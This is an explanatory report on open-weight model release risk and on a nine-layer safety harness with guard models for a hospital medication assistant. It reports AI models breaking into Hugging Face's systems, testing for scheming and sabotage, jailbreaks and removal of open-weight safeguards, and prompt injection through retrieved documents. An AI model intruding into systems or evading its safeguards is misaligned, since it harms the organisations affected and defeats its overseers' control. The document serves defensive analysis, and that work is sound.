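marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

If several free models can already do the same things, the two terms are nearly equal and the release adds almost nothing to misuse, even if the model's abilities sound alarming on their own.

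Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company applied this idea to Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its own tests covered weapons-related knowledge, hacking and more ordinary misuse. They included harmful prompts in text, images and audio, across 17 languages, mixed with harmless look-alikes. Four outside organisations then tested the models before release. For instance, the safety group FAR.AI probed for weapons and hacking capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also made and tested versions that complied with harmful requests, because anyone who downloaded the models could make such versions. These were no more dangerous than other open-weight models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

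This was a better assessment than most, but Thinking Machines made the decision itself, and its account gives conclusions without scores.

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open-weight models, which is reasonable for a model that trails the best of them. The right comparison is less clear for a model that leads them. Criminals gain from the release of an open-weight model even if it can do no more than an existing closed one, because the closed model's developer can block requests and ban users. But users can sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat safeguards across many subjects, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fair baseline is therefore the part of a closed model's ability that a criminal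 can actually use.

Marginal risk is also a poor test when many developers apply it one after another. Suppose each release adds 2% to expected harm and a regulator objects only to increases above 5%, so every release passes. RAND's review alone covered 37 model families from a sixteen-month period, and 37 such releases would more than double expected harm (1.02³⁷ ≈ 2.08).

That example exaggerates the pace, since most new model families are weaker than the best one already available. But the best models do improve quickly. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.3 54.4%. All three came out in the summer of 2026. Comparing GLM-5.3 only with Kimi K3 would miss more than a quarter of that summer's rise.

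A developer can reply that holding back its own models would achieve little while its rivals keep releasing theirs. That is often true, so someone other than the developers should track the combined risk from these releases. One way to do this would be to compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model of two years earlier, as well as with the latest one.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

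Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review how risk accumulates across releases. Their framework, published in November 2026, considers four dimensions of risk and is meant to help developers decide whether and how to release a model. Z.ai develops open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in where the limits fall.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
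|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where the model runs, for whom and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, including with no oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could set off harm | Everyone gets access at once, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do that makes a harm possible | Evaluators have to consider what a well-resourced group could make of it, beyond what it does as released |
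| Societal resilience | How well a society withstands and recovers from harm | Defenders get the model too, but may adapt more slowly than attackers |

Developers are supposed to judge the four factors together. A model crosses the threshold when the first three exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues set a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones because developers have so little control over an open-weight model after release. A capability that would be tolerable behind an API might therefore be too dangerous to release with open weights.

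The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even allowing for versions that other people modify to do harm. The developer can release the weights, with documentation and monitoring.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, or limits it to vetted researchers, approved uses or an API.
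- **Red:** The model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong here after its release, only hosts, defenders and others outside the company can still respond.

The framework gives no numbers for combining the dimensions, so two careful evaluators could put the same model in different zones. It also considers the resilience of "the receiving society", although a release reaches every society on the same day. A large bank may withstand a new hacking tool that would shut a rural clinic for a week, and the framework doesn't specify whose resilience should determine the limit.

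The framework sets a lower limit for open models, which shows that Z.ai's involvement hasn't made it lenient on every point. But the framework's main example of a well-managed release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3, so that case needs a closer look.

### What happened with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing a safety framework for it. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

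CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it never refused on ten longer exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. Its refusals in these tests seem to have depended more on the stated purpose than on the task itself. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI and the other group used different tests, which probably explains why their results differ.

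Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find software flaws, and that the model's ability to exploit them also more than doubled, which the company hadn't intended. Citing the risks, Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened API access, and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after the August launch.

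Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the weights after a download. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models they tried. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with other evidence that people can remove the built-in safeguards of open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers did so with all 21 models they tested.

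Evidence of the model's danger is mixed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an open model. It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. However, the American and British government institutes found in July that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it in an average of 20 tasks. This result was reassuring about Kimi K3, but much less so about GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher on the same benchmark.

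The staging let outsiders examine GLM-5.3 while Z.ai could still change its plans, but two weeks gave everyone else very little time to prepare. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April, those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, each needing a repair that thousands of organisations had to install. Many hospitals take longer than two weeks to schedule an update to a ward computer.

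### Filtering the training data

If safeguards added at the end of training are so easy to remove, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data, for example by removing documents about biological weapons. Besides removing the model's refusals, a user would then have to train it on the missing knowledge.

The evidence for this approach is encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes an experiment with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. Filtering was over ten times more effective than later safeguards at resisting attempts to retrain a model for harm, without a significant loss of performance elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but also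 removed many harmless documents.

The same review found that results depend on the subject and on how developers build the filter. Filtering appears to work for whole fields of science, but less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. One version of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Developers may also discover a filtering mistake only after a long and expensive training run.

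Cybersecurity knowledge is probably the hardest to filter out, as Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggested. Attackers rely on so much ordinary programming knowledge that a filter strict enough to remove it would ruin the model for legitimate work. Filtering looks more promising in biology because, as Thinking Machines points out, much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents. A strong enough model might still work out some of these findings by general reasoning.

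A user can also get around filtering by giving the model the documents left out of its training data. If the model is connected to a library of hazardous papers, it can read them and use what they contain. This limits how well filtering protects against a well-prepared attacker, and it affects what a public body can safely publish.

### Publishing a derivative or a dataset

A public body that publishes its own fine-tuned model becomes a small-scale developer and, like the original developer, can't recall the file. Publishing modified models is already common. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models. A good translation model for a neglected language would help many public bodies and be of little use to a criminal.

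The added risk of misuse should be measured against the model the public body started from. If a hospital trains GLM-5.3 on discharge letters and publishes the result, it adds almost nothing to what a poisoner could already learn from GLM-5.3. The hospital still has to make sure the new model can't reproduce patients' details. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless, so the hospital should also test the model with the same harmful requests before and after training. If the new model complies noticeably more often, the hospital should repair it or keep it private.

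A derivative built to answer every question, perhaps for a poisons unit, is a harder case. Tse and colleagues warn that people without technical skill don't have to modify a model if a more capable team publishes an unsafe version for them. A poisons unit that published its model would be such a team. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of unsafe versions already on Hugging Face, so one more would add little if it contained no new knowledge. But a version that specialists had trained on real poisoning cases would be more accurate than the rest, and its marginal risk would come from that accuracy.

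Releasing a dataset can matter more than releasing a derivative model, because the dataset can still be used with new models after the derivative is outdated. That includies models filtered to remove the very knowledge the dataset contains. Ten thousand anonymised drafts about blood pressure tablets are harmless in this respect. But a well-organised collection of laboratory methods for growing dangerous pathogens could restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out, even if every paper in it is already public, because finding and sorting the papers is much of the work.

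A licence that prohibits harmful use won't solve the problem. Tse and colleagues note that such restrictions often disappear when others modify a model and upload it again. The hospital can publish its software, its test results and any harmless data, and share the hazardous part directly with colleagues whose identity it has checked.

### When the work itself needs hazardous knowledge

Some public staff need the information that safeguards are meant to withhold. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and moved through them over a weekend. The company's security team had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent this material to closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. A log full of attack commands looks much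 like a request for help with an attack. The team then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the credentials in the log in-house, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, reports that the intruder turned out, days later, to be a pair of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one. These closed models did the damage, and an open-weight model helped to investigate it.

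Anthropic has set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse help with ransomware, evading detection and stealing data, among other things, because it believes such help benefits attackers far more than defenders. That may well be right across millions of customers but wrong for a particular incident team. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use their models most capable of security exploits. A public cyber-defence team should apply long before it needs access, since approval may not come during an attack. It should also follow Hugging Face's advice to keep a capable, already checked model on its own machines.

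An outbreak team could meet the same refusals when it asks how a pathogen spreads or why a treatment has stopped working. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions in more detail than American models did, but it didn't measure whether the answers were correct. The team's own specialists would have to check them, because a confident wrong answer about how a disease spreads could lead the team to send protective equipment to the wrong wards.

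Public-interest use adds to misuse by others mainly through dishonest staff and theft. A thief gains nothing by copying an unmodified public model from the outbreak team, but gets a specialist tool if the team has fine-tuned the model on hazardous material. It is safer to leave the model as it is and keep the hazardous documents in a separate, locked library that the model can search only for named staff. A filtered model would suit this arrangement well, because the documents would make up for its missing knowledge without adding that knowledge to other people's copies.

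### The debate over release

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what developers should publish. Their positions fall roughly into three groups.

Supporters of wide release want models to be open by default and defenders to be properly equipped. AI Frontiers' commentary argues that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only on strong evidence of serious harm. It points out that a dangerous answer from a model is rarely enough to cause a disaster, because banks can block suspicious payments and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials. If the best models stay closed, public agencies will have to rent them from a few companies whose work they can't inspect. Z.ai says advanced security tools should be available to small teams as well as to the partners of closed developers, and the Hugging Face incident supports this. Saxe complains that defenders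 were denied Mythos just as attackers gained strong open-weight models.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that a defence that stops one attack can be reused against millions more. That works for organisations with security staff who can install it. A small hospital may have only one technician, so wide release protects it only if someone pays for help. The AI Frontiers commentary also claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, which is hard to maintain for hacking after GLM-5.3.

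Advocates of staged release would widen access as the evidence allows. Thinking Machines proposes early access for defenders and vetted researchers, followed by monitored public access, with open weights only if the results support it. Until the weights are released, the developer can still close accounts or change its mind. Özcan and colleagues object to developers deciding alone, and want shared standards, with stricter conditions for stronger models and, in some cases, weights that only verified users can obtain. OpenAI published a worst-case test when it released gpt-oss, but DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar capability without publishing anything comparable.

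Staged release also has weaknesses. Every extra user could leak the weights, and a single leaked copy ends the process. A company under commercial pressure may move through the stages to meet a release date it has already chosen. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving a model to the next stage. One of the intermediate stages it recommends is letting customers fine-tune models on the developer's servers, and it sells a service, Tinker, that does this.

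A third group would restrict access at chokepoints, the few places that many users have to pass through. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right points. Hosting sites are one candidate, because they can check who downloads a risky model or stop offering it. The UK AI Security Institute says halting downloads can slow a model's spread. Cloud companies are another candidate for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Slowing the spread could be useful, since the institute, in a separate study of hacking skills, treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

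Skilled and well-funded groups that are blocked from one host will go to another in a different country, but many less capable groups may give up or settle for something weaker. Blocking the wrong people is a bigger problem. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off far more people than it was aimed at. A government could make a similar mistake with a hosting site, and hospitals would lose access to updates along with everyone else.

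The right choice among the three policies depends on the model. For models like Inkling, which add little to what is already public, wide release brings real benefits at little extra risk. If a model clearly outperforms every other open one at hacking or dangerous biology, its developer should release it in stages, involve outside evaluators and give defenders months to prepare. Chokepoints make most sense for derivatives built to cause harm or stripped of safeguards. Hosting sites could remove these without affecting ordinary hospitals, and the few public teams that need such a model could apply for access under their own names.

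## Building the harness, layer by layer

Suppose a ward doctor in the hospital group asks the assistant about a 76-year-old woman with a urinary infection. The doctor wants to prescribe trimethoprim, a common antibiotic. The patient already takes ramipril for high blood pressure, and her kidneys have weakened. Both drugs can raise the potassium in her blood, and a high enough level can stop the heart. The harness around this request has nine layers.

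| Layer | Takes in | Decides | Catches | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and purpose | Log-in, role, open patient record | Whether this person may ask about this patient | Outsiders, staff without access to the record | Authorised staff with bad motives |
| 2. Input check | The typed request | Whether it fits the assistant's task | Off-task and openly harmful requests | Harmful requests in clinical language |
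| 3. Retrieval | The request and the record | Which documents the model receives | Outdated or unapproved sources | Missing or misfiled documents |
| 4. Fixed format | The request and the documents | What goes in each field of the draft | Missing doses, units or sources | A wrong value in the right field |
| 5. Coded rules | The draft's fields and the record | Whether a value breaks a limit | Overdoses, coded allergies, listed interactions | Permitted doses that don't suit the patient |
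| 6. Output check | The draft, its sources and a policy | Whether the wording breaks the policy | Vague warnings, unsupported claims | Errors in the sources themselves |
| 7. Tool and data limits | Each action the software attempts | Whether its account permits the action | Changed prescriptions, data sent outside | Misuse of permitted actions |
| 8. Clinician approval | The draft, sources and flags | Approve, correct or reject | Errors that knowledge of the patient reveals | Plausible errors, read in a hurry |
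| 9. Logging | Records from every other layer | What to keep, and for how long | Nothing at the time | Anything the software didn't record |

### From log-in to draft

The doctor opens the assistant from inside the patient's record, so the record system can pass on who is asking, in what role and about which patient. The system issues a temporary access token that opens only this record, so the assistant can't read anything the doctor couldn't. Any looseness in the hospital's existing permissions carries over to this layer, so if every nurse can open every record, a nurse can ask the assistant about a neighbour.

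The trimethoprim question passes the input check. Questions about lethal doses are much harder to screen, because a poisons specialist has good reason to ask them and a poisoner can copy the specialist's wording. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical queries with realistic framing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while UltraMedical, a medical derivative from the same family, did so for 61.2%. A hospital that picks such a derivative can't count on the model to refuse what the input check lets through. Allowing questions about poisoning only from the few roles that need them is more practical than guessing each user's motive.

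Retrieval software then searches the record and the hospital's approved guidelines, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Here it should find the ramipril, the latest kidney and potassium results, and the antibiotic guideline. This makes the model less dependent on what it learned in training. But if the potassium result is in a scanned letter that the software can't read, the model will write its draft without it, and the draft may look complete. The software should list what it looked for and didn't find. Attackers can also plant instructions to the model in the documents it retrieves, which is called prompt injection.

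The model writes its draft as a form with separate fields for drug, dose, frequency, duration, monitoring and source. The software can enforce the form by allowing only tokens that fit it at each step. In this example, the draft is for 200 mg of trimethoprim twice a day for three days, with "blood tests as usual" under monitoring and the antibiotic guideline as the source.

### Coded rules

An ordinary program can now check the form. It multiplies 200 mg by two and compares the result with the hospital's daily limit of 400 mg. It looks for a trimethoprim allergy, then looks up each of the patient's drugs in an interaction table. The table lists an interaction between trimethoprim and ramipril and requires a monitoring instruction. The monitoring field isn't empty, so the draft passes.

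The program would have stopped a dose of 2,000 mg every time. It can't check whether "blood tests as usual" will lead anyone to measure potassium. It also depends on the record, so it will miss an allergy that someone typed into a free-text note.

Rules are the better choice wherever pharmacists can express a condition in numbers or codes. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (Broyde and Joshi, 2026) compared simple and complex checks on clinical text. A set of fixed search patterns found names, dates and record numbers with 98.5% accuracy in 0.05 milliseconds, while a large language model acting as judge was 99.6% accurate and took about a second. The gap in accuracy was wider when the task was to tell harmful medical requests from legitimate ones. A simple classifier based on word counts got 77% right and the language model 94%. Much of the simple classifier's success came from vocabulary. When Broyde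 and Joshi removed telltale words such as "without" and "fake" from the requests, its score fell to 68% and the language model's to 89%.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model handles the wording of the monitoring field. Most guard models are language models that developers have trained further to produce labels. The older kind, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, learned a fixed list of categories, such as violence or self-harm, from many labelled examples.

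Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, show how such a verdict can become an adjustable score. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw score, z, for every candidate. Their guard keeps only the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" and converts them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) ÷ (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

If "safe" scores 1.2 and "unsafe" 0.8, the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.40. A hospital that flags everything above 0.3 would flag this text, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. Qwen3Guard offers a coarser choice through a middle label, "controversial", which a strict setting counts as unsafe and a loose setting counts as safe.

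A classifier of this kind learns the boundary from its trainers' examples, without being given the policy they had in mind. It has no category for "fails to mention a potassium test", and adding one would mean collecting examples and training it again.

The newer kind of guard takes two inputs, a written policy and the text to judge, so the hospital can change the policy by editing a page of text. The guard can write out how the policy applies before it gives a label, but this takes time, so some developers shorten or skip the reasoning. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter guard that accepts a policy as a yes-or-no question, returns a score from a single token, and runs on one 16-gigabyte graphics processor. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives a quick label first and goes through the rules one by one only when its confidence in that label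 is low.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, the best-known open guard that reasons from a written policy. It is derived from OpenAI's general gpt-oss models and comes in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI lists the larger one at 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active, and it fits on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The smaller one has 21 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active.

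OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard with a method from its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company gave Safety Reasoner labelling tasks with policies and used reinforcement learning to reward judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning.

OpenAI's main test gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got the label right under every one. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. The much bigger GPT-5 scored 43.2%, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and the original gpt-oss models about 32%. A model that scores 46% on this test could have much higher accuracy on each policy. For example,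 if a test used ten policies and a model judged each correctly 93% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so its score can't be converted into an accuracy for a single policy.

Guards have more trouble with policies that contain exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave guards 1,000 conversations and asked which rules of an accompanying policy each conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard named exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases. With about 29 rules, some of which waived or tightened others, it did so in 2.0%, compared with 35.3% for the closed GPT-5.5. When asked about one rule at a time and given the relevant context, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 42.3% on the harder policies. The hospital should therefore give the guard a few short policies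 in separate calls, even though each call costs extra.

That cost is small for the hospital. If the policy, the draft, the cited passages and the guard's reasoning total 4,500 tokens, 10,000 drafts a month would use 45 million tokens, or about 14 euros at the 0.30 euros per million tokens assumed earlier for a small hosted model. OpenAI warns that the guard can be slow and compute-intensive, but its technical report gives no timings. A few seconds' delay would matter little to a doctor who needs a minute to read the draft, but a great deal on a platform with millions of posts, where OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and sends the reasoning model only the text they pick out. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power.

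OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The guard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as proof of why the guard chose a label. The guard can also be tricked by planted instructions. In one prompt-injection test, the larger model resisted 73% of attempts and the smaller 51%, each doing worse than the gpt-oss model it came from. That test used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the rates may differ when they label text. Even so, a hospital shouldn't make the guard its only defence against such attacks.

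### Other guards, other languages and medicines

Two public test sets allow a rough comparison. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a guard's flags that are right with the share of bad texts it flags, and a perfect score is 100. The gpt-oss-safeguard results come from OpenAI and the others from Wang and Li. Wang and Li also averaged results over six English and three Chinese sets of user prompts.

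| Guard | OpenAI's 2022 set | ToxicChat | English average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model | 82.9 | 79.3 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model | 82.9 | 79.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 81.3 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.8 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 81.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 82.1 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.5 | 53.8 | 76.2 | 68.3 |

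On ordinary harmful content, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard's loose setting perform about equally well. OpenAI built the 2022 set and applied its own policies to it, which probably helped its model. Wang and Li rank their own guard first in both averages, but they had no similar stake in how the others ranked. On ToxicChat, the strict and loose settings of one model differ by almost 14 points, more than many rival models differ from each other, so where a test draws the line between safe and harmful content matters as much as which guard is best.

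The ranking also changes with the content. *SafePro* (2026) tested guards on unsafe instructions in professional work, giving gpt-oss-safeguard a custom policy. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard reached 50.5% detection accuracy and Qwen3Guard-8B only 10.9%, presumably because few of the instructions matched Qwen3Guard's fixed categories. Results for newer guards also depend on the test. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter guard was more accurate than the closed GPT-5.2 on one benchmark of written policies. GPT-5.2 did better on another, DynaBench, which *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2026) introduced to train and test guards that apply written policies.

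Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both score lower on the Chinese prompts than on the English ones, although the two averages cover different tests. The drop can be much larger in languages with less training text. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) reports scores on 100 simple unsafe prompts. The scores imply that the smallest Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, caught 98 in English and 61 in Bengali. The version with 8 billion parameters caught 98 in English and 91 in Bengali. The test contained no safe prompts, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

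OpenAI published language results for gpt-oss-safeguard only for general knowledge questions in chat. The smaller model scored 82% in Spanish and 53% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning effort. These scores suggest how well the model understands each language, but they don't measure how well it applies a policy in either one.

A fair multilingual test is difficult to build. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from local regulations in 13 language settings and uses test cases written directly in each language. Native speakers agreed with its labels only 81.6% of the time, so small differences between guards' scores on such a test mean little.

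Ordinary guards are weakest on medication. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 5,001 cases, each with a prescription and a patient profile. Ibuprofen, for instance, is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone on the blood thinner warfarin. The researchers tested guards as released, then trained them on 3,769 of the cases and had them write out a check of each type of risk before giving a verdict. The test cases used 11 drugs that didn't appear in training.

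| Guard | Miss rate, as released | False alarms, as released | Miss rate, trained | False alarms, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 13.5% | 28.0% | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 6.6% | 60.9% | 4.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 2.6% | 80.3% | 4.2% | 8.9% |

As released, Llama Guard 2 flagged nearly every prescription, so it caught nearly all the unsafe ones. Removing the patient's details hardly changed the untrained models' verdicts, so they were reacting mainly to the prescription's wording. Training on fewer than 4,000 cases fixed much of this, and a large hospital's pharmacists could collect that many.

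The trained guards' results are probably optimistic, because a language model wrote the cases, medical students checked only about a tenth of them, and each patient profile was a tidy table of 20 fields. On real patient data, the trained guards found most hazards but raised many false alarms, and only 27% to 41% of the risk types they flagged were correct. Even at Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate of 10.9%, the hospital would see about 1,100 flags a month on sound drafts. Khosravi and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, so the hospital would have to run that comparison itself.

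### Writing the hospital's policy

A policy for a guard model has to be more literal than one for staff. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria and examples. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens, though the model can handle about 10,000, and reports that each added policy slightly reduces accuracy. A shorter version for the output check might read:

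> **Instruction:** Compare the draft with the source passages it cites. Return 1 (violation), 0 (no violation) or E (send to a pharmacist).
>
> **Definition:** A *condition* is a test or dose limit that a cited passage requires for a patient like this one.
>
> **Criteria:** Return E if two cited passages conflict. Otherwise, return 1 if the draft omits a condition or states it without the detail needed to act on it. If neither applies, return 0.
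>
> **Examples:** If the source requires a lithium level after one week, "Measure lithium level in 7 days" gets 0 and "Watch for lithium side effects" gets 1.

Suppose the hospital's guideline tells doctors who combine trimethoprim with ramipril to measure potassium on day three. A draft that says "blood tests as usual" violates the policy above because it names neither the test nor the day. If an earlier version of the policy had told the guard to flag drafts that "generally omit important safety information", the same draft could easily have passed because it mentions blood tests. OpenAI's guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually" for this reason.

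A policy can also be too strict. If it required the draft to repeat every warning in the source, the guard would flag a draft that orders the potassium test but leaves out the warning about nausea. Doctors would soon learn to ignore the flags. Running each wording on a few hundred drafts that pharmacists have already judged is the only way to find out how the guard applies it.

The policy should also name the relevant local terms. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a written policy for stopping confidential material from reaching coding assistants, and about a third of its test prompts were in Korean. A rule on Korean confidentiality markings helped more than any other change to the policy. A hospital in Brussels might list the French and Dutch phrases its doctors use for "avoid" and "use with caution".

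The policy above covers only whether the draft is faithful to its sources, and a faithful draft can still be a bad idea for this patient. *CareGuardAI* (2026) scores each answer separately for clinical risk and for invented content. The hospital could do the same with two guard calls, using a guard trained on medication cases to score clinical risk.

### Tools, approval and the log

The limits on tools and data apply throughout. The assistant's account can read one patient's record and save a draft, but it can't send email, open outside websites or change a prescription. If a planted instruction gets past every other check, it can still corrupt the draft, but it can't make the assistant send the record to a stranger.

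The doctor then receives the draft with the guard's flag, the relevant line of the guideline and a link to the source. She changes the monitoring field to "potassium on day 3" and approves the draft. Approval protects patients only if doctors read the drafts, and testing is needed to find out how often they catch errors.

The log records the request, the retrieved documents, the exact versions of the model and policy, the result of every check, and the doctor's edit. It does not prevent errors at the time, but any later investigation or monitoring will rely on it. Because it contains patient data, it needs the same protection as the patient's medical record.

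### Choices that decide how the harness fails

A guard from the same family as the main model is convenient to run, but the two models probably learned from much of the same text. If both learned an outdated dose, the guard may not flag it. A hospital that writes its drafts with a Qwen model therefore has some reason to prefer gpt-oss-safeguard or another unrelated guard. The best evidence for mixing families is indirect. Broyde and Joshi, who both work for Google Cloud, tested a small trained classifier and Google's Gemini on 1,000 synthetic texts under four hospital policies. The classifier made 11 mistakes and Gemini made 8, with none in common. They didn't test a pair from the same family.

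The number of missed violations also depends on how the two checks are combined. In the same experiment, Broyde and Joshi simulated a system in which Gemini reviewed everything the classifier flagged and decided whether to clear it. The pair missed 16 of 500 violations, more than Gemini alone (7) or a version of the classifier alone (9), because Gemini cleared some correct flags. When Gemini reviewed only the cases the classifier was uncertain about, the pair missed between 3 and 6. Estimating how much such combinations reduce harm overall requires a separate calculation.

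Blocking suits rules that are almost never wrong, such as a maximum dose. The guard should flag drafts rather than block them, because blocking 1,100 sound drafts a month would push doctors to work around the system. A high-confidence flag on a dangerous drug could go to a pharmacist before the doctor sees the draft.

The hospital also has to decide what happens when a check is down. A check that fails closed holds the draft back, and one that fails open lets it through unchecked. Doctors can write medication advice without the assistant for an afternoon, so here every check before approval should fail closed. This shouldn't lock anyone out of the patient's record. Failing open makes more sense where there is no good fallback. For example, an unchecked translation with a clear warning may be better than none for a patient who can't otherwise describe her chest pain.

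A model's refusal to answer is harder to notice than an outage. In the SafePyramid tests, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model refused in 4.0% of cases when given the full policy, and the larger one in 0.5%. Those conversations covered subjects such as fraud and sexual content, so medication drafts would probably cause fewer refusals. But badly written software might treat a missing answer as "no violation", so the harness should accept only a valid label and count anything else as a failed check.

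### A working system in Brussels

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, has built many of these layers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on the hospital's server. Doctors open it inside Epic, the hospital's record system, which issues an access token limited to the user's role and the selected patient.

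The software adds the patient's allergies, conditions and medicines to each question, with the date of each entry so that the model can identify entries that may be out of date. It also includes up to 20 signed documents from the record, with a total limit of 50,000 characters, and up to ten recent documents from the Brussels health network. For medical literature, the model searches a local copy of selected PubMed articles and picks the three most relevant results. A program called vLLM runs the model and can force its output into a set format. Each answer lists its sources, and links open only hospital-approved addresses. Patient data never leave the hospital's network.

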